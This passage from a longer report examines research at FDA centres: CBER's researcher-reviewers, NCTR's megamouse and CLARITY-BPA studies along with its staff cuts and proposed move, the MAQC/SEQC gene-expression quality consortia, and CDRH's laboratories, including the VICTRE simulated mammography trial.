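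The members were in a good position to judge the quality of the science but a poor one to judge its effect on reviews. They learned about CBER through a series of calls with its staff and a one-day visit, at which CBER presented examples of research it considered influential. Their report contains no survey of companies and no comparison of reviews by different kinds of reviewer. CBER's director invited the members and CBER wrote their assignment, but they included employees of Amgen, GlaxoSmithKline and Celgene, which makes their praise a little more credible than CBER's own statements.

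The subcommittee also used academic measures, counting the vaccines scientists' outside funding and papers in major journals as evidence of success. Funding and papers show that other scientists respect the work, but not that reviewers use it. The vaccines office has received support from NIH, the Department of Defense and the Gates Foundation, among others. This money lets FDA do more research than Congress pays for, but a laboratory that depends on it has a reason to study what the funder cares about.

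### Divided time and divided interests

The 2017 subcommittee found that when an application or an emergency needed attention, research was likely to be among the first things to suffer, along with conferences and peer review. Emergencies could leave some programs short of staff for long periods. The members therefore recommended that CBER consider giving researcher-reviewers some "protected time" for research, travel money, and sabbaticals in university laboratories. Critics of in-house research have the opposite concern, that it delays reviews.

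If the subcommittee was right, research probably wasn't delaying urgent reviews very much. But then some researcher-reviewers may have been doing too little research to get the benefits expected from combining the two roles. Protected research time would help, but someone else would have to do the reviewing during those hours. Protected time may also be necessary for recruitment, since companies pay much better than FDA, as the subcommittee pointed out.

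It is also unclear how much bench work a reviewer needs. CBER has about 100 postdoctoral and recent-graduate fellows, and they and the technicians presumably do many of the experiments that the principal investigators plan. A senior scientist may go years without running a particular assay and still understand very well how it fails. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CBER closed its laboratories except for essential work, then brought people back for about 32 hours a week before they returned full time, according to Elkins. Reviews continued meanwhile. The scientists clearly kept their knowledge while away from the bench, though this is little evidence of what would happen after ten years away.

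Another objection is that researcher-reviewers may judge their own rivals. CBER scientists have worked on improved mumps vaccines and a vaccine against norovirus, and companies may bring competing ideas to the same office. FDA counts 101 invention reports, patents and new licenses from CBER employees since 2019, and 177 technology transfer agreements in 2023. A reviewer who has spent years on one approach might be too hard on another, or too easy on a company that uses the reviewer's own method. Reviewers also see confidential data that could give them ideas for new experiments.

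Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules deal better with financial interests, such as owning shares in the applicant, than with a scientist's attachment to a theory. The review team provides some protection because other members judge the clinical trial and the statistics, but they may have to accept the researcher-reviewer's judgment on specialized manufacturing questions. CBER could reduce the danger by having a second scientist check the manufacturing review whenever the first reviewer has a competing project. Full-time reviewers with no research of their own would be especially useful as second reviewers.

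### The 2003 transfer to CDER

The best chance to test this came when FDA moved many therapeutic proteins from CBER to CDER. Companies hoped for quicker, easier reviews, while the former division director quoted by Pink Sheet expected slower ones. If the director was right, reviews of these proteins should have slowed after the move, or at least sped up less than reviews of other products.

Published comparisons of that kind are hard to find, and a simple one would be misleading because CDER's staff was growing rapidly at the time. Tables in the FDA Science Board's 2007 report show that CBER's headquarters staff fell from the equivalent of 975 full-time employees in fiscal 2003 to 797 in 2004, while CDER's rose from 1,901 to 2,190, so CDER gained 111 more positions than CBER lost. CDER positions paid for by user fees rose by 230, or 31 percent, in that year. Some of these may have gone to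 people who came from CBER, but CDER clearly had many more people to do reviews. If reviews became faster, the extra staff might be the reason, and their work could hide any harm from the loss of research.

After the move, CDER at first kept many of the reviewers together in a separate unit, the Office of Drug Evaluation VI. Pink Sheet's *FDA Biologics Center Performance To Be Reviewed By Advisory Committees* noted that this office was still using CBER's facilities, and that a coming review of CBER would probably cover the arrangement. FDA was also reportedly completing a plan to merge the drug and biologics teams that reviewed cancer treatments. So for some time many of the same people continued to review the proteins, and they may still have had access to laboratories. Any loss of expertise would have appeared gradually, as these reviewers retired or left and CDER replaced them with people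 who had never worked in a laboratory.

Average approval times for the two centers are even less helpful, because the transfer changed what each center reviewed. CBER kept some products that were much less familiar than the proteins it gave up, so its average could have grown longer even if every product was reviewed the same way as before. CDER's average could have changed for the same reason. Companies were also learning how to make therapeutic proteins, so later applications may have had fewer faults.

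CBER could run a better test because, according to FDA's 2012 plan, its researcher-reviewers perform the same review activities as full-time review scientists. It could randomly assign comparable manufacturing sections to the two groups, then compare how many serious faults each group finds, how long companies take to fix them, and how often the approved products later have manufacturing problems. Without random assignment, managers may give the most unusual products to the scientists who know the field best, and those reviews would look slow however good the reviewers were.

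## The National Center for Toxicological Research

NCTR is separate from application review, so if such separation causes a laboratory's research to drift from regulatory needs, NCTR's research should have drifted. Its two best-known animal studies, funding sources and collaborators help show whether this happened.

### From weapons plant to toxicology center

The government established the National Center for Toxicological Research in 1971 as a "national scientific resource," according to FDA's budget request for fiscal 2026. It took over buildings near Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where the Army had made biological weapons until President Nixon ended the offensive program in 1969. The center was to study the health effects of long-term exposure to low doses of chemicals, and how far results in animals apply to people.

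This work needs a lot of room. *Federal Cuts Hit Home*, a 2025 opinion piece by Bryan Barnhouse, lists NCTR at 500 acres, with about a million square feet of buildings. Barnhouse runs the Arkansas Research Alliance, which manages the state's relationship with the center, so he is hardly neutral, but the center's size is not in dispute. That space made possible an experiment that few other laboratories could have housed.

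### The megamouse experiment

Toxicologists usually give animals much larger doses of a chemical than people will get, because large doses cause enough tumors to count. They then have to estimate the risk at small doses. If tumors rise in a straight line with dose, a hundredth of the dose carries a hundredth of the added risk. If there is a threshold, a small enough dose carries no added risk. Both assumptions can fit the same high-dose results, so the choice between them can decide whether a regulator allows a chemical in food.

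In the 1970s NCTR tried to measure the low end of the dose-response curve directly. The experiment, formally named ED01 for the "effective dose" that causes tumors in 1 percent of animals, became known as the megamouse study. The scientists fed thousands of mice 2-acetylaminofluorene (2-AAF), a chemical already known to cause liver and bladder cancer. They used several doses and killed some of the mice at planned times to see when tumors appeared as well as how many there were.

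The scientists needed so many mice because a small experiment can easily miss a rare effect. Suppose a dose gives cancer to 1 mouse in 100 and untreated mice never get it. In a group of 50 treated mice, the chance of seeing no tumors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so the experiment would probably miss the effect. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one tumor, the scientists would need 299 treated mice.

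Real mice do get tumors without any help, which makes the problem much worse. The experimenter has to tell a small increase from ordinary variation between two groups. If *p*₁ is the proportion of untreated mice with tumors and *p*₂ the proportion of treated ones, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The last term increases the sample size most, because halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number of mice needed.

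| Tumors in untreated mice | Tumors in treated mice | Mice needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,100 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,700 |
| 5% | 5.1% | about 750,000 |

An experiment with several doses can use smaller groups because scientists fit one curve to the data from all the doses. Measuring an added risk near 1 percent still takes thousands of animals. The last row of the table shows why nobody has measured much smaller risks. Regulators often worry about risks far smaller than one in a thousand, which no animal study can measure.

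Liver tumors rose roughly in proportion to the dose, even at the low end, while bladder tumors stayed close to their normal level at low doses and then rose steeply, as they would if there were a threshold or something close to one. Even this enormous experiment, on one chemical in one kind of mouse, did not produce a single curve that regulators could apply to everything else, and it showed that they should be wary of assuming one.

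ED01 addressed a problem that all of FDA's centers shared, because every regulator who sets a limit for a carcinogen has to assume something about low doses. The study was remote from the review of any particular product. No reviewer with a pending application could have waited for the result, and nobody could repeat the study for each new chemical. A company would have had little reason to pay for an answer that applied to everyone's products, and a laboratory with a queue of applications would probably never have started the work.

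### CLARITY-BPA

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA), which weakly mimics estrogen, to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. By the time of the CLARITY-BPA project, many university scientists had reported that low doses harmed laboratory animals, while the standard toxicity tests that regulators rely on had found little harm. Each side thought the other was using the wrong methods.

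CLARITY-BPA was an attempt to get government and university scientists to use the same animals. NCTR ran it with the National Toxicology Program, a federal testing program based at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and a group of university laboratories. NCTR's part, the core study, was a conventional long-term toxicity test in rats. Its staff gave BPA to pregnant rats through a tube into the stomach, and later dosed the pups directly. They stopped dosing some pups at weaning, to see whether early exposure alone did harm, and continued dosing others for up to two years.

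The study used a wide range of BPA doses and two kinds of comparison group. Some rats got no BPA, and others got ethinyl estradiol, the synthetic estrogen in many birth control pills, to check that these rats would respond to an estrogen. NCTR also supplied the university laboratories with animals and tissues from the study, coded to hide each rat's dose. The university scientists looked for subtler changes than a standard test covers, in organs such as the brain, prostate and ovary.

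In the core study, published in 2018, NCTR's scientists found few differences between the treated and untreated rats, and most of those differences did not increase with dose. FDA said the results supported its view that the authorized uses of BPA were safe. Several of the university laboratories, however, reported effects at low doses, some of which were weaker or absent at higher doses. In the core study too, among females whose dosing stopped at weaning, mammary tumors were more common at the lowest dose but not at the higher ones.

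The dispute was largely about how to interpret such a pattern. To a conventional toxicologist, an effect that disappears as the dose rises looks like chance. A study that compares many organs at many doses will produce some false positives. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 100 comparisons with no real effect will produce about five "significant" differences. The university scientists answered that hormones don't behave like ordinary poisons. Cells can respond to a low dose of a hormone and shut down their response to a high one, so one might expect the effect to rise and then fall as the dose increases. In their view, FDA's rule for excluding chance findings would also exclude the effect they were looking for.

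They also thought this strain of rat was too insensitive to estrogen, and that the stress of tube feeding could hide small effects. In an earlier NCTR study of BPA, the supposedly unexposed control animals had turned out to have some BPA in their blood, and if that happened again, the treated and untreated groups would look more alike. They objected that FDA announced its conclusion before anyone had combined the core results with theirs.

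Sharing the animals removed one source of disagreement, but the main one remained because the two sides had not agreed in advance on which results would count as harm. The safety of BPA was FDA's own question, and the core study followed methods that regulators accept, so I would not call NCTR's role here drift in the usual sense. If anything, the critics thought that NCTR was too close to regulators' habits and too far from current research on hormones, which can happen when a separate center is loyal to the agency it serves.

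### Who chooses the projects and who pays

The FDA Science Board's 2007 subcommittee was concerned instead that much of NCTR's research was "funded and driven by other agencies." It made a similar complaint about FDA's partnerships in general, most of which seemed to arise because another agency needed work done for its own purposes. NCTR had just hired an associate director to find out what the other centers needed, but the subcommittee still saw an urgent need to tie NCTR's work to FDA's main problems. It called for a rigorous review of NCTR by people inside and outside the agency.

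Research done with outside money can still serve FDA. NCTR's work on brominated vegetable oil involved the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and it helped FDA decide to revoke the additive's authorization. The risk is that a laboratory with expensive animal rooms to keep busy will accept any work that comes with funding. Its scientists may then be productive and its partners satisfied while FDA's reviewers get little useful research.

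NCTR's Science Advisory Board provides regular outside review. Its subcommittees examine the research divisions, and the product centers attend its meetings. The performance table in FDA's fiscal 2026 budget request gives a rough idea of whether the center has moved closer to reviewers since 2007. Of the eight results listed for 2023, four were joint work with CBER or CDER, one was with the publisher Elsevier, and three list no partner. Of the seven targets for 2025, six list a product center, and five of those list CDER.

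Several of the CDER projects seem to address questions that a reviewer might ask. One concerns possible psychiatric effects of long-term use of the asthma drug montelukast. Another is meant to supply data for guidance to companies on using small laboratory models of the liver to test drug safety. Barnhouse also mentions AskFDALabel, an NCTR system that uses language models to find information in drug labels, which reviewers otherwise have to search by hand. NCTR also manages the Perinatal Health Center of Excellence, which funds research on pregnancy and early infancy led by scientists at NCTR, CBER, CDER and CDRH.

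This is encouraging, but FDA chose the examples to justify a budget, and "in collaboration with" can mean anything from a shared experiment to a few comments on a draft. The targets are also easy to meet. FDA labels five of NCTR's six performance measures "output," and it counted one as met in 2023 when scientists submitted a paper on growing Zika virus in a miniature model of the testis. It counted another as met based on early findings from a *Salmonella* test that still needed more work. By contrast, the device center has to report how many applications it decides on time. NCTR published 117 papers in fiscal 2024, but FDA does not report how many reviews or rules used them.

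Barnhouse argues that NCTR's lack of a regulatory mission is a strength because it lets the center prepare for what FDA will need later. His best example is FDA's use of the center's expertise to respond to the adulteration of pet food and infant formula in China. ED01 also supports his argument. But preparing for future needs is also the easiest justification for a project that nobody currently wants, so it works best when someone later checks which needs arose.

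### Staff cuts and the proposed move

NCTR lost about 75 employees in the spring of 2025. Arkansas Business' *Federal Layoffs Hit Arkansas FDA Lab, Leaving Research In Limbo* attributed the losses to layoffs, resignations and the earlier dismissal of probationary staff, who were on paid leave while courts considered their cases. All were government employees, and they made up roughly a quarter of the center's 285. Barnhouse also put the loss at about 25 percent, but applied it to the whole workforce of 500, including contractors, and so arrived at 125 people.

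Most of those who left worked in finance, human resources, communications and procurement. The remaining scientists can't order chemicals or equipment without procurement officers, and Arkansas Business reported that researchers could continue only until their materials ran out. Long animal studies are especially vulnerable because an interruption in the second year can waste the first year's work.

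The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 would then have made the losses permanent, cutting NCTR from $77.7 million to $56.3 million and from 287 full-time positions to 209. Congress rejected most of the cut. The Congressional Research Service puts the center's funding at $78 million in 2025 and $72 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is only about 7 percent higher than in 2021, before adjusting for inflation. Funding for the device program rose by 46 percent over the same period, helped by user fees that NCTR doesn't receive.

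The fiscal 2027 proposal would move NCTR into a new CDC center with the CDC's occupational safety institute and environmental health center, the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. HHS argues that the government's work on chemical hazards has been "fragmented and reactive."

The argument has some merit, since NCTR already works with the environmental health institute and several of these bodies study the same chemicals. But the new center would study toxic exposures, and five of NCTR's seven targets for 2025 were joint projects with FDA's drug center. A study of an asthma drug's side effects would fit awkwardly with research on workplaces and polluted sites. FDA would also become one more outside agency asking NCTR for help, nearly the opposite of what the 2007 subcommittee wanted.

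So far Congress has not gone along with the move. The House passed its FDA funding bill on June 4, 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*), by a vote of 212 to 210 (Power 107, *U.S. House narrowly passes bill to fund USDA, FDA in 2027*). The committee's text, published by the U.S. Congress, keeps NCTR as a separate item in FDA's budget and gives it $69.5 million. It would also require the health secretary to get approval from both houses' appropriations committees before using the money to relocate an office or reorganize a program.

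That bill is not yet law. Smith (2026) reports in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that on September 1 the House cleared a stopgap measure to fund the government until December 11. At the end of November, neither chamber had finished the year's 12 spending bills, and Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. Stopgaps generally continue existing funding, so another one would keep NCTR at FDA for now, with about its 2026 budget.

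## Joint testing of gene-expression and sequencing methods

In 2005 NCTR set out to determine how far FDA reviewers could trust the data that companies had begun sending on the activity of thousands of genes. The center could not do this alone, because competing manufacturers made the instruments and most of their users worked elsewhere. It therefore recruited companies, universities and other agencies to measure the same samples and compare their results.

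### Why early results worried reviewers

Cells use a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows roughly how active the gene is. A microarray is a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Each spot on it holds a probe, a piece of DNA that sticks to the copies of one gene. A technician labels the sample with a fluorescent dye and washes it over the chip, and a scanner records how brightly each spot glows. Researchers usually compare two samples, such as livers from treated and untreated rats, and list the genes whose activity differs.

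Early microarray studies produced lists of genes that disagreed badly. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* (Shi, Jones and colleagues, 2008) reports that one group tested identical RNA on three commercial makes of microarray and found only four genes common to all three lists. Two other groups looked for genes characteristic of stem cells, using the same make of microarray and similar study designs. Each found about 200 genes, but only six were on both lists.

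FDA had invited companies to submit such data voluntarily, outside formal review, so that both sides could learn how to use it. Its scientists then tried to reproduce the companies' analyses. *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* (Xu, Thakkar and colleagues, 2016) reports that even a slight change in the statistical method could produce substantially different results, and so a different biological interpretation. A company and a reviewer could therefore disagree about a drug's effect on the liver even if neither had made a mistake.

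### The first project and its mixture check

The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) consortium published its first results in 2006. More than 130 scientists from 51 organizations took part, according to the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences*. They used two commercial RNA standards, a general human reference RNA (sample A) and RNA from human brain (sample B), and two mixtures of them. Sample C was three parts A to one part B, and sample D was the reverse. The consortium tested seven microarray platforms, most of them at three laboratories, and each laboratory measured every sample five times. It also measured about 1,000 genes with TaqMan, an established method that handles one gene at a time.

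The mixtures let the scientists check an instrument without knowing the true amount of any RNA. If a gene reads 100 in sample A and 20 in sample B, it should read 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 in C, and 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 in D. The table compares an accurate instrument with two faulty ones. The numbers in brackets are the readings predicted from each instrument's results for A and B.

| Sample | Accurate instrument | Adds 10 to every reading | Can't read above 90 |
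|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| C (3:1) | 80 (80) | 90 (90) | 80 (72.5) |
| D (1:3) | 40 (40) | 50 (50) | 40 (37.5) |
| B | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The check catches the instrument that can't read above 90 but not the one that adds 10 to every reading. That second instrument shows the gene as 3.7 times as active in A as in B, when the true figure is 5. Passing the check therefore shows only that readings rise in step with the amount of RNA.

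In *Reproducibility of microarray data*, Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007) applied a version of this check to five of the platforms. On each, at least 96 percent of genes followed the mixture relationship.

The consortium's main measure of agreement was overlap, the percentage of genes that two lists of the same length have in common. Shi and colleagues found that overlap depended heavily on how researchers chose the genes. When they ranked genes by fold change, how many times more active a gene is in one sample than the other, lists from two laboratories using the same platform generally overlapped by about 90 percent. Lists from different platforms overlapped by about 70 to 85 percent, and microarray lists overlapped with TaqMan lists by 80 to 85 percent after the researchers excluded genes whose activity was too faint to detect. When they ranked genes by statistical significance instead,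 as the discouraging early studies had, two laboratories using the same platform agreed on only 20 to 40 percent of the top 100.

This happens because significance depends on the size of a difference relative to the noise, and five measurements give only a rough estimate of the noise. Shi and colleagues gave the example of a gene that is truly four times as active in one sample as in another. In repeated experiments, its measured fold change would mostly stay between 3.5 and 4.5, but its *p*-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, could range from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 10 billion. When thousands of genes are ranked and only the top 100 are listed, the same gene could appear on one laboratory's list but not another's, so the early studies were partly measuring how unstable their own rankings were.

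### Objections from inside and outside FDA

Chen and colleagues, statisticians at NCTR itself, were among the sharpest critics. They argued that overlap between gene lists is a poor measure of whether the lists are correct. When they ranked genes by significance, the top 100 from two platforms shared only 14, yet each of the other 86 differed by at least 8.5-fold between the samples, so both lists were almost certainly right. Conversely, if two laboratories listed every gene on the chip, their lists would overlap by 100 percent but would not show which genes differed between the samples.

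Chen and colleagues also thought that high correlations could be misleading. Fold changes between samples A and B ranged from less than a thousandth to more than a thousand, and over a range that wide, two platforms can correlate well while disagreeing about many individual genes. When they tested each gene separately, 30 percent of genes showed inconsistent patterns across the five platforms. They conceded that the test was unusually sensitive because repeated measurements of one sample vary little.

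Their most important objection for a regulator was that the consortium's method would produce a list of false positives for a drug that had no effect. The consortium recommended ranking genes by fold change after applying a lenient significance cutoff. With 12,091 genes and a cutoff of 5 percent, about 600 would pass by chance. Shi and colleagues replied with simulations in which adding a significance cutoff to the fold-change ranking reduced false positives to the level of ranking by significance alone. But their simulated samples always contained some real differences, so the simulations did not fully answer the objection. With a stricter cutoff of 0.1 percent, only about 12 genes would pass by chance.

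Samples A and B were also easy to tell apart, because brain RNA differs from a general reference RNA in thousands of genes. A mildly toxic drug may change only a few genes, and by less. Samples C and D are a harder test because no gene can differ more than threefold between them, and the overlap between laboratories was much lower for that pair. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that samples A and B lacked the natural biological variation between individual people or animals, but cited a companion rat study that supported the same way of choosing genes.

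Klebanov and Yakovlev, who were not part of the consortium, used its data in *How high is the level of technical noise in microarray data?* to estimate how much noise the instruments add. On one platform, the noise was small compared with the differences between people. Repeated measurements of a gene at five of the six laboratories had an average standard deviation of 0.11 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.62 among 88 leukemia patients. The sixth laboratory, which they left out of that average, had a standard deviation of 0.67, so a reviewer who knows that a platform is reliable still needs to know which laboratory ran it.

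Employees of several microarray manufacturers helped write the consortium's papers, and they had an interest in showing that the technology worked. The consortium's best protection against any resulting bias was publishing its data, which let NCTR's dissenting statisticians, as well as Klebanov and Yakovlev, do their own analyses.

### Thirty thousand predictive models

Companies also wanted to use gene activity to predict outcomes, such as whether a chemical would cause tumors or a cancer patient would survive. *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* (MAQC Consortium, 2010) describes a second project, which tested such predictions. The project leader gave 36 teams six data sets, covering lung and liver toxicity in rodents and three human cancers, and asked them to predict up to 13 outcomes. The teams built more than 30,000 models.

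The 13 outcomes had code letters, and only the project leader knew which four were controls. Two were the patients' sex, which gene activity predicts very well, so a team that failed to predict it had probably made an error. The other two were random labels, which cannot be predicted, so a team that seemed to predict them was mistaken.

Each team proposed a method, received comments from other participants and from a group of FDA and industry statisticians, and built its models. It then had to freeze them before the consortium tested them on data the team had never seen. Afterwards the teams swapped the training and test data and repeated the work.

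The consortium scored models mainly with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and *FP* and *FN* the numbers of wrong ones, it is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure. In one test, chemotherapy had eliminated the tumors of only 15 of 100 breast cancer patients, so a model that always predicted failure would be right 85 times but find none of the patients who benefited. A model that picked out 15 patients and was right about six of them would be right only 82 times, but it would score 0.29 because it found some of the patients who benefited. The median score among the 17 teams that attempted every outcome was similar, at 0.31.

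The outcome the teams were trying to predict explained more than 65 percent of the variation in scores, and no other factor explained as much as 8 percent. Models generally did well at predicting liver damage in rats and whether a breast tumor had estrogen receptors, but poorly at predicting cancer survival. For some clinical outcomes, gene activity seemed to add little to predictions based on ordinary facts about the patient.

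Results also depended on the team's skill. Across the 11 outcomes that anyone could predict, the best team's models averaged 0.53 and the worst team's 0.26. Simple methods often did as well as complicated ones. The top teams came mainly from industry and had years of experience, while the bottom teams were mostly graduate students or less experienced researchers. The industry teams' success supports the view that companies know more than FDA about using a new method, but a company could not easily have run the contest, because its competitors would have had to trust it with the answers.

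Testing the frozen models also exposed overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in the data used to build it. Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 genes that have nothing to do with survival. Hundreds will still appear related to it by chance. If the researcher picks the best 20 using all the patients and then sets some patients aside as a test, the model will seem to work because the test patients helped determine which genes were chosen. The consortium found this kind of mistake among teams that had greatly overestimated how well their models would perform. Even the 13 models it selected as the best generally did worse on the new data than on the original data.

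Most teams' estimates were reasonably good, however. Across 18,060 models, the correlation between performance on the original data and on the new data was 0.84. For the 13 selected models it was 0.95, which the consortium attributed partly to careful review of the teams' methods. But because each outcome had only one selected model, much of that correlation may reflect how much easier some outcomes were to predict than others.

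The controls also revealed errors in the medical records. Nearly every model predicted a different sex from the one recorded for eight neuroblastoma patients, and when the scientists checked, they found that three of the records were wrong.

### From microarrays to sequencing

By then laboratories were moving to RNA sequencing, which reads the RNA copies directly instead of using probes chosen in advance. The third project, Sequencing Quality Control (SEQC), published its results in 2014. According to Xu and colleagues, it involved more than 180 participants from 73 organizations in 12 countries and generated over 100 billion reads, or short stretches of sequence. The scientists tested samples A to D again, this time on three sequencing platforms, and added RNAs of known concentration as a further check.

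Comparisons between samples again proved more reliable than measurements of absolute amounts. When two laboratories sequenced the same sample on the same platform, as many as 10,000 genes could appear to differ, although none should have. Yet the laboratories largely agreed about which genes differed between two samples. Researchers should therefore measure treated and untreated animals in the same laboratory.

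*variancePartition*, a software paper from an outside group, reports a more favorable result for the technology. In its reanalysis of data from six of the laboratories, the choice of sample explained a median of 87.5 percent of the variation in a gene's activity, and the choice of laboratory explained about 3 percent. The differences between laboratories can still be statistically significant, because even a small difference becomes significant after enough measurements if it is consistent. The samples were also very different from one another, and the laboratory's share would have been larger if they had been more similar.

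SEQC also included a more realistic test on the livers of rats treated with 15 chemicals. Among highly active genes, microarrays and sequencing agreed on about 75 percent of those affected, but they agreed on only 35 percent among the least active genes, where sequencing was probably more accurate. The two methods agreed most on chemicals with strong effects, so a reviewer should be most careful when the apparent effect is weak.

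A fourth project, SEQC2, turned mainly to DNA sequencing, including tests for cancer mutations. *The Sequencing Quality Control 2 study* (Mercer, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes its aims as comparing technologies, developing reference materials and finding out what makes results inaccurate. FDA's *MicroArray/Sequencing Quality Control (MAQC/SEQC) Publications* lists 25 papers from 2021 and 2022 and none later. Their subjects include tests for tumor DNA in blood and the sequencing of single cells. One study found that cancer gene panels performed differently in different regions of the genome. Another found that preserved tumor tissue had deteriorated more in some parts of a block than in others.

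Reference samples with known mutations are useful for evaluating blood tests because a laboratory can miss a rare mutation by chance. If 1 DNA fragment in 1,000 carries the mutation, a laboratory that examines 1,000 fragments has a 37 percent chance of finding no mutated fragments. In a patient, a negative result doesn't show whether the mutation was absent or missed.

### What FDA and companies adopted

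The first project had the clearest effect on regulation. It helped FDA write a companion to its guidance for companies on submitting gene data, and a draft was out for comment by the 2007 conference. Most FDA centers took part in the consortium, which gave reviewers more influence over the work than they usually have over a separate research center.

The consortium's reference samples may have been even more useful. Xu and colleagues report that laboratories and biotechnology companies widely adopted them to check their staff's proficiency and develop new technologies. Outside scientists still use the mixtures to test software, as in *Mixture models reveal multiple positional bias types in RNA-Seq data* and *Impact of gene annotation choice on the quantification of RNA-seq data*. FDA didn't require anyone to use the samples, so their adoption is good evidence that people found them helpful.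 But companies already sold the two RNAs, and the consortium's contribution was to choose them, mix them and publish a large body of results that others could compare with their own.

The second project had less influence on the rules. The consortium stated that its guidelines were not FDA recommendations for submissions, and by the time it published them, FDA had already approved microarray tests for breast cancer prognosis and for identifying where a tumor began. In 2011, Chen, Shi and colleagues wrote in *Selecting a single model or combining multiple models for microarray-based classifier development?* that microarrays had been slow to reach clinical use, largely because some outcomes are so hard to predict. Better methods could not solve that problem, but knowing about it could keep a company from pursuing a hopeless project.

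Xu and colleagues hoped that SEQC2 would lead to objective standards for the quality of sequencing data that FDA could use in its decisions. They cite the earlier guidance and the popularity of the reference samples as successes, but give no example of an application that FDA decided differently because of the consortium's work. SEQC published its results nine years after sequencers of this kind went on sale in 2005, so companies had to choose instruments and methods long before the consortium could tell them how well those instruments and methods worked.

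## Device testing and computer modelling

Device makers often replace a product within a few years, so a test method that takes nine years to develop is of little use to them. The laboratories at CDRH publish test methods and software that companies can use while still designing a device. They have also spent more than a decade working out when a reviewer should rely on a computer simulation.

### The laboratories and their tools

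CDRH's research arm is the Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories (OSEL). FDA's *Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories*, an archived page from 2009, lists its duties as testing products, developing standard test methods for CDRH and industry, studying new technologies before companies submit them, supplying data for national and international standards, and training CDRH staff. OSEL now has 20 research programs, according to FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*. Its scientists study subjects as different as mammography, blood flow through pumps and the heating of metal implants in MRI scanners.

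Unlike CBER's researcher-reviewers, OSEL's scientists usually advise a reviewer in another office, who handles the application and asks for their help with technical questions. This gives the scientists regular contact with new products without responsibility for whole applications, but it works only if the reviewer realizes there is a question to ask.

Companies mostly encounter OSEL through its catalog of regulatory science tools. FDA's *Science & Engineering Laboratories* reports more than 100 of them, including laboratory methods and phantoms, which are objects that stand in for part of the body during a test. The tools are meant to save companies from inventing their own test methods. Some are free software, such as iMRMC, which estimates how much an imaging study's result depends on which patients and readers happened to take part. In RAPS's *CDRH lab chief encourages stakeholders to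 suggest regulatory science tools*, OSEL's director, Ed Margerrison, invited companies to propose the tools that would help them most. This is a sensible way to keep the catalog relevant to their needs, although companies will naturally ask for tools that make approval easier.

### VICTRE, a simulated breast imaging trial

An ordinary mammogram is a flat X-ray image, in which normal tissue can hide a tumor above or below it. Digital breast tomosynthesis takes X-rays from many angles and reconstructs the breast in slices. Siemens sought FDA approval for its tomosynthesis system as a replacement for flat mammography by running a trial that took about four years, used seven clinical sites and exposed each woman to radiation twice.

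Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, tried to reproduce that trial entirely by computer. They called the project VICTRE, for Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation, and it had five steps:

1. A program generated 3,000 breasts with randomly arranged fat, glands, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, in four classes of density. A mechanical model then compressed them as a mammography machine would. Computing errors ruled out 14, leaving 2,986.
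2. The scientists inserted lesions into 1,944 of the breasts. Each lesion was either a 5-millimeter mass with spiky edges or a cluster of five tiny calcium deposits.
3. A second program followed simulated X-rays through each breast to a detector modelled on the Siemens machine, and produced both kinds of image.
4. Thirty computer readers, each trained on a different set of images, scored small regions according to how likely they were to contain a lesion.
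5. The scientists compared the readers' performance on the two kinds of image.

Both trials measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen case with a lesion higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect reading gives 1.

| | Human trial | VICTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 326 women | 2,986 simulated |
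| Readers | 31 radiologists | 30 computer readers |
| AUC, flat mammography | 0.818 | 0.901 |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.861 | 0.960 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | +0.043 | +0.059 |
| Gain, masses | +0.065 | +0.090 |
| Gain, calcium deposits | −0.047 | +0.027 |

The difference between the overall gains is small enough that it could be due to chance. Badano and colleagues concluded that FDA would have made a similar decision about this machine from the simulated data. They also estimated that VICTRE used a third of the resources of the human trial. The main computation took about two weeks, and the whole project took 21 months.

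The agreement is more impressive because the scientists did not tune the model to produce it. They adjusted the lesions until performance on flat mammograms matched published values, but they did not analyze tomosynthesis performance while developing the models. However, the human trial was already over, and nobody had to rely on the simulation to make a decision.

The results for calcium deposits are less reassuring, because the simulation found a gain from tomosynthesis where the human trial found a loss. Badano and colleagues still call the results consistent, because in both trials tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with deposits. The human result is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.032, so there may have been no real loss. But the two trials differ by 0.074, or about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 50 times. A regulator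 with only the simulation would have been confident that tomosynthesis was better at finding these deposits, and the human trial did not support that.

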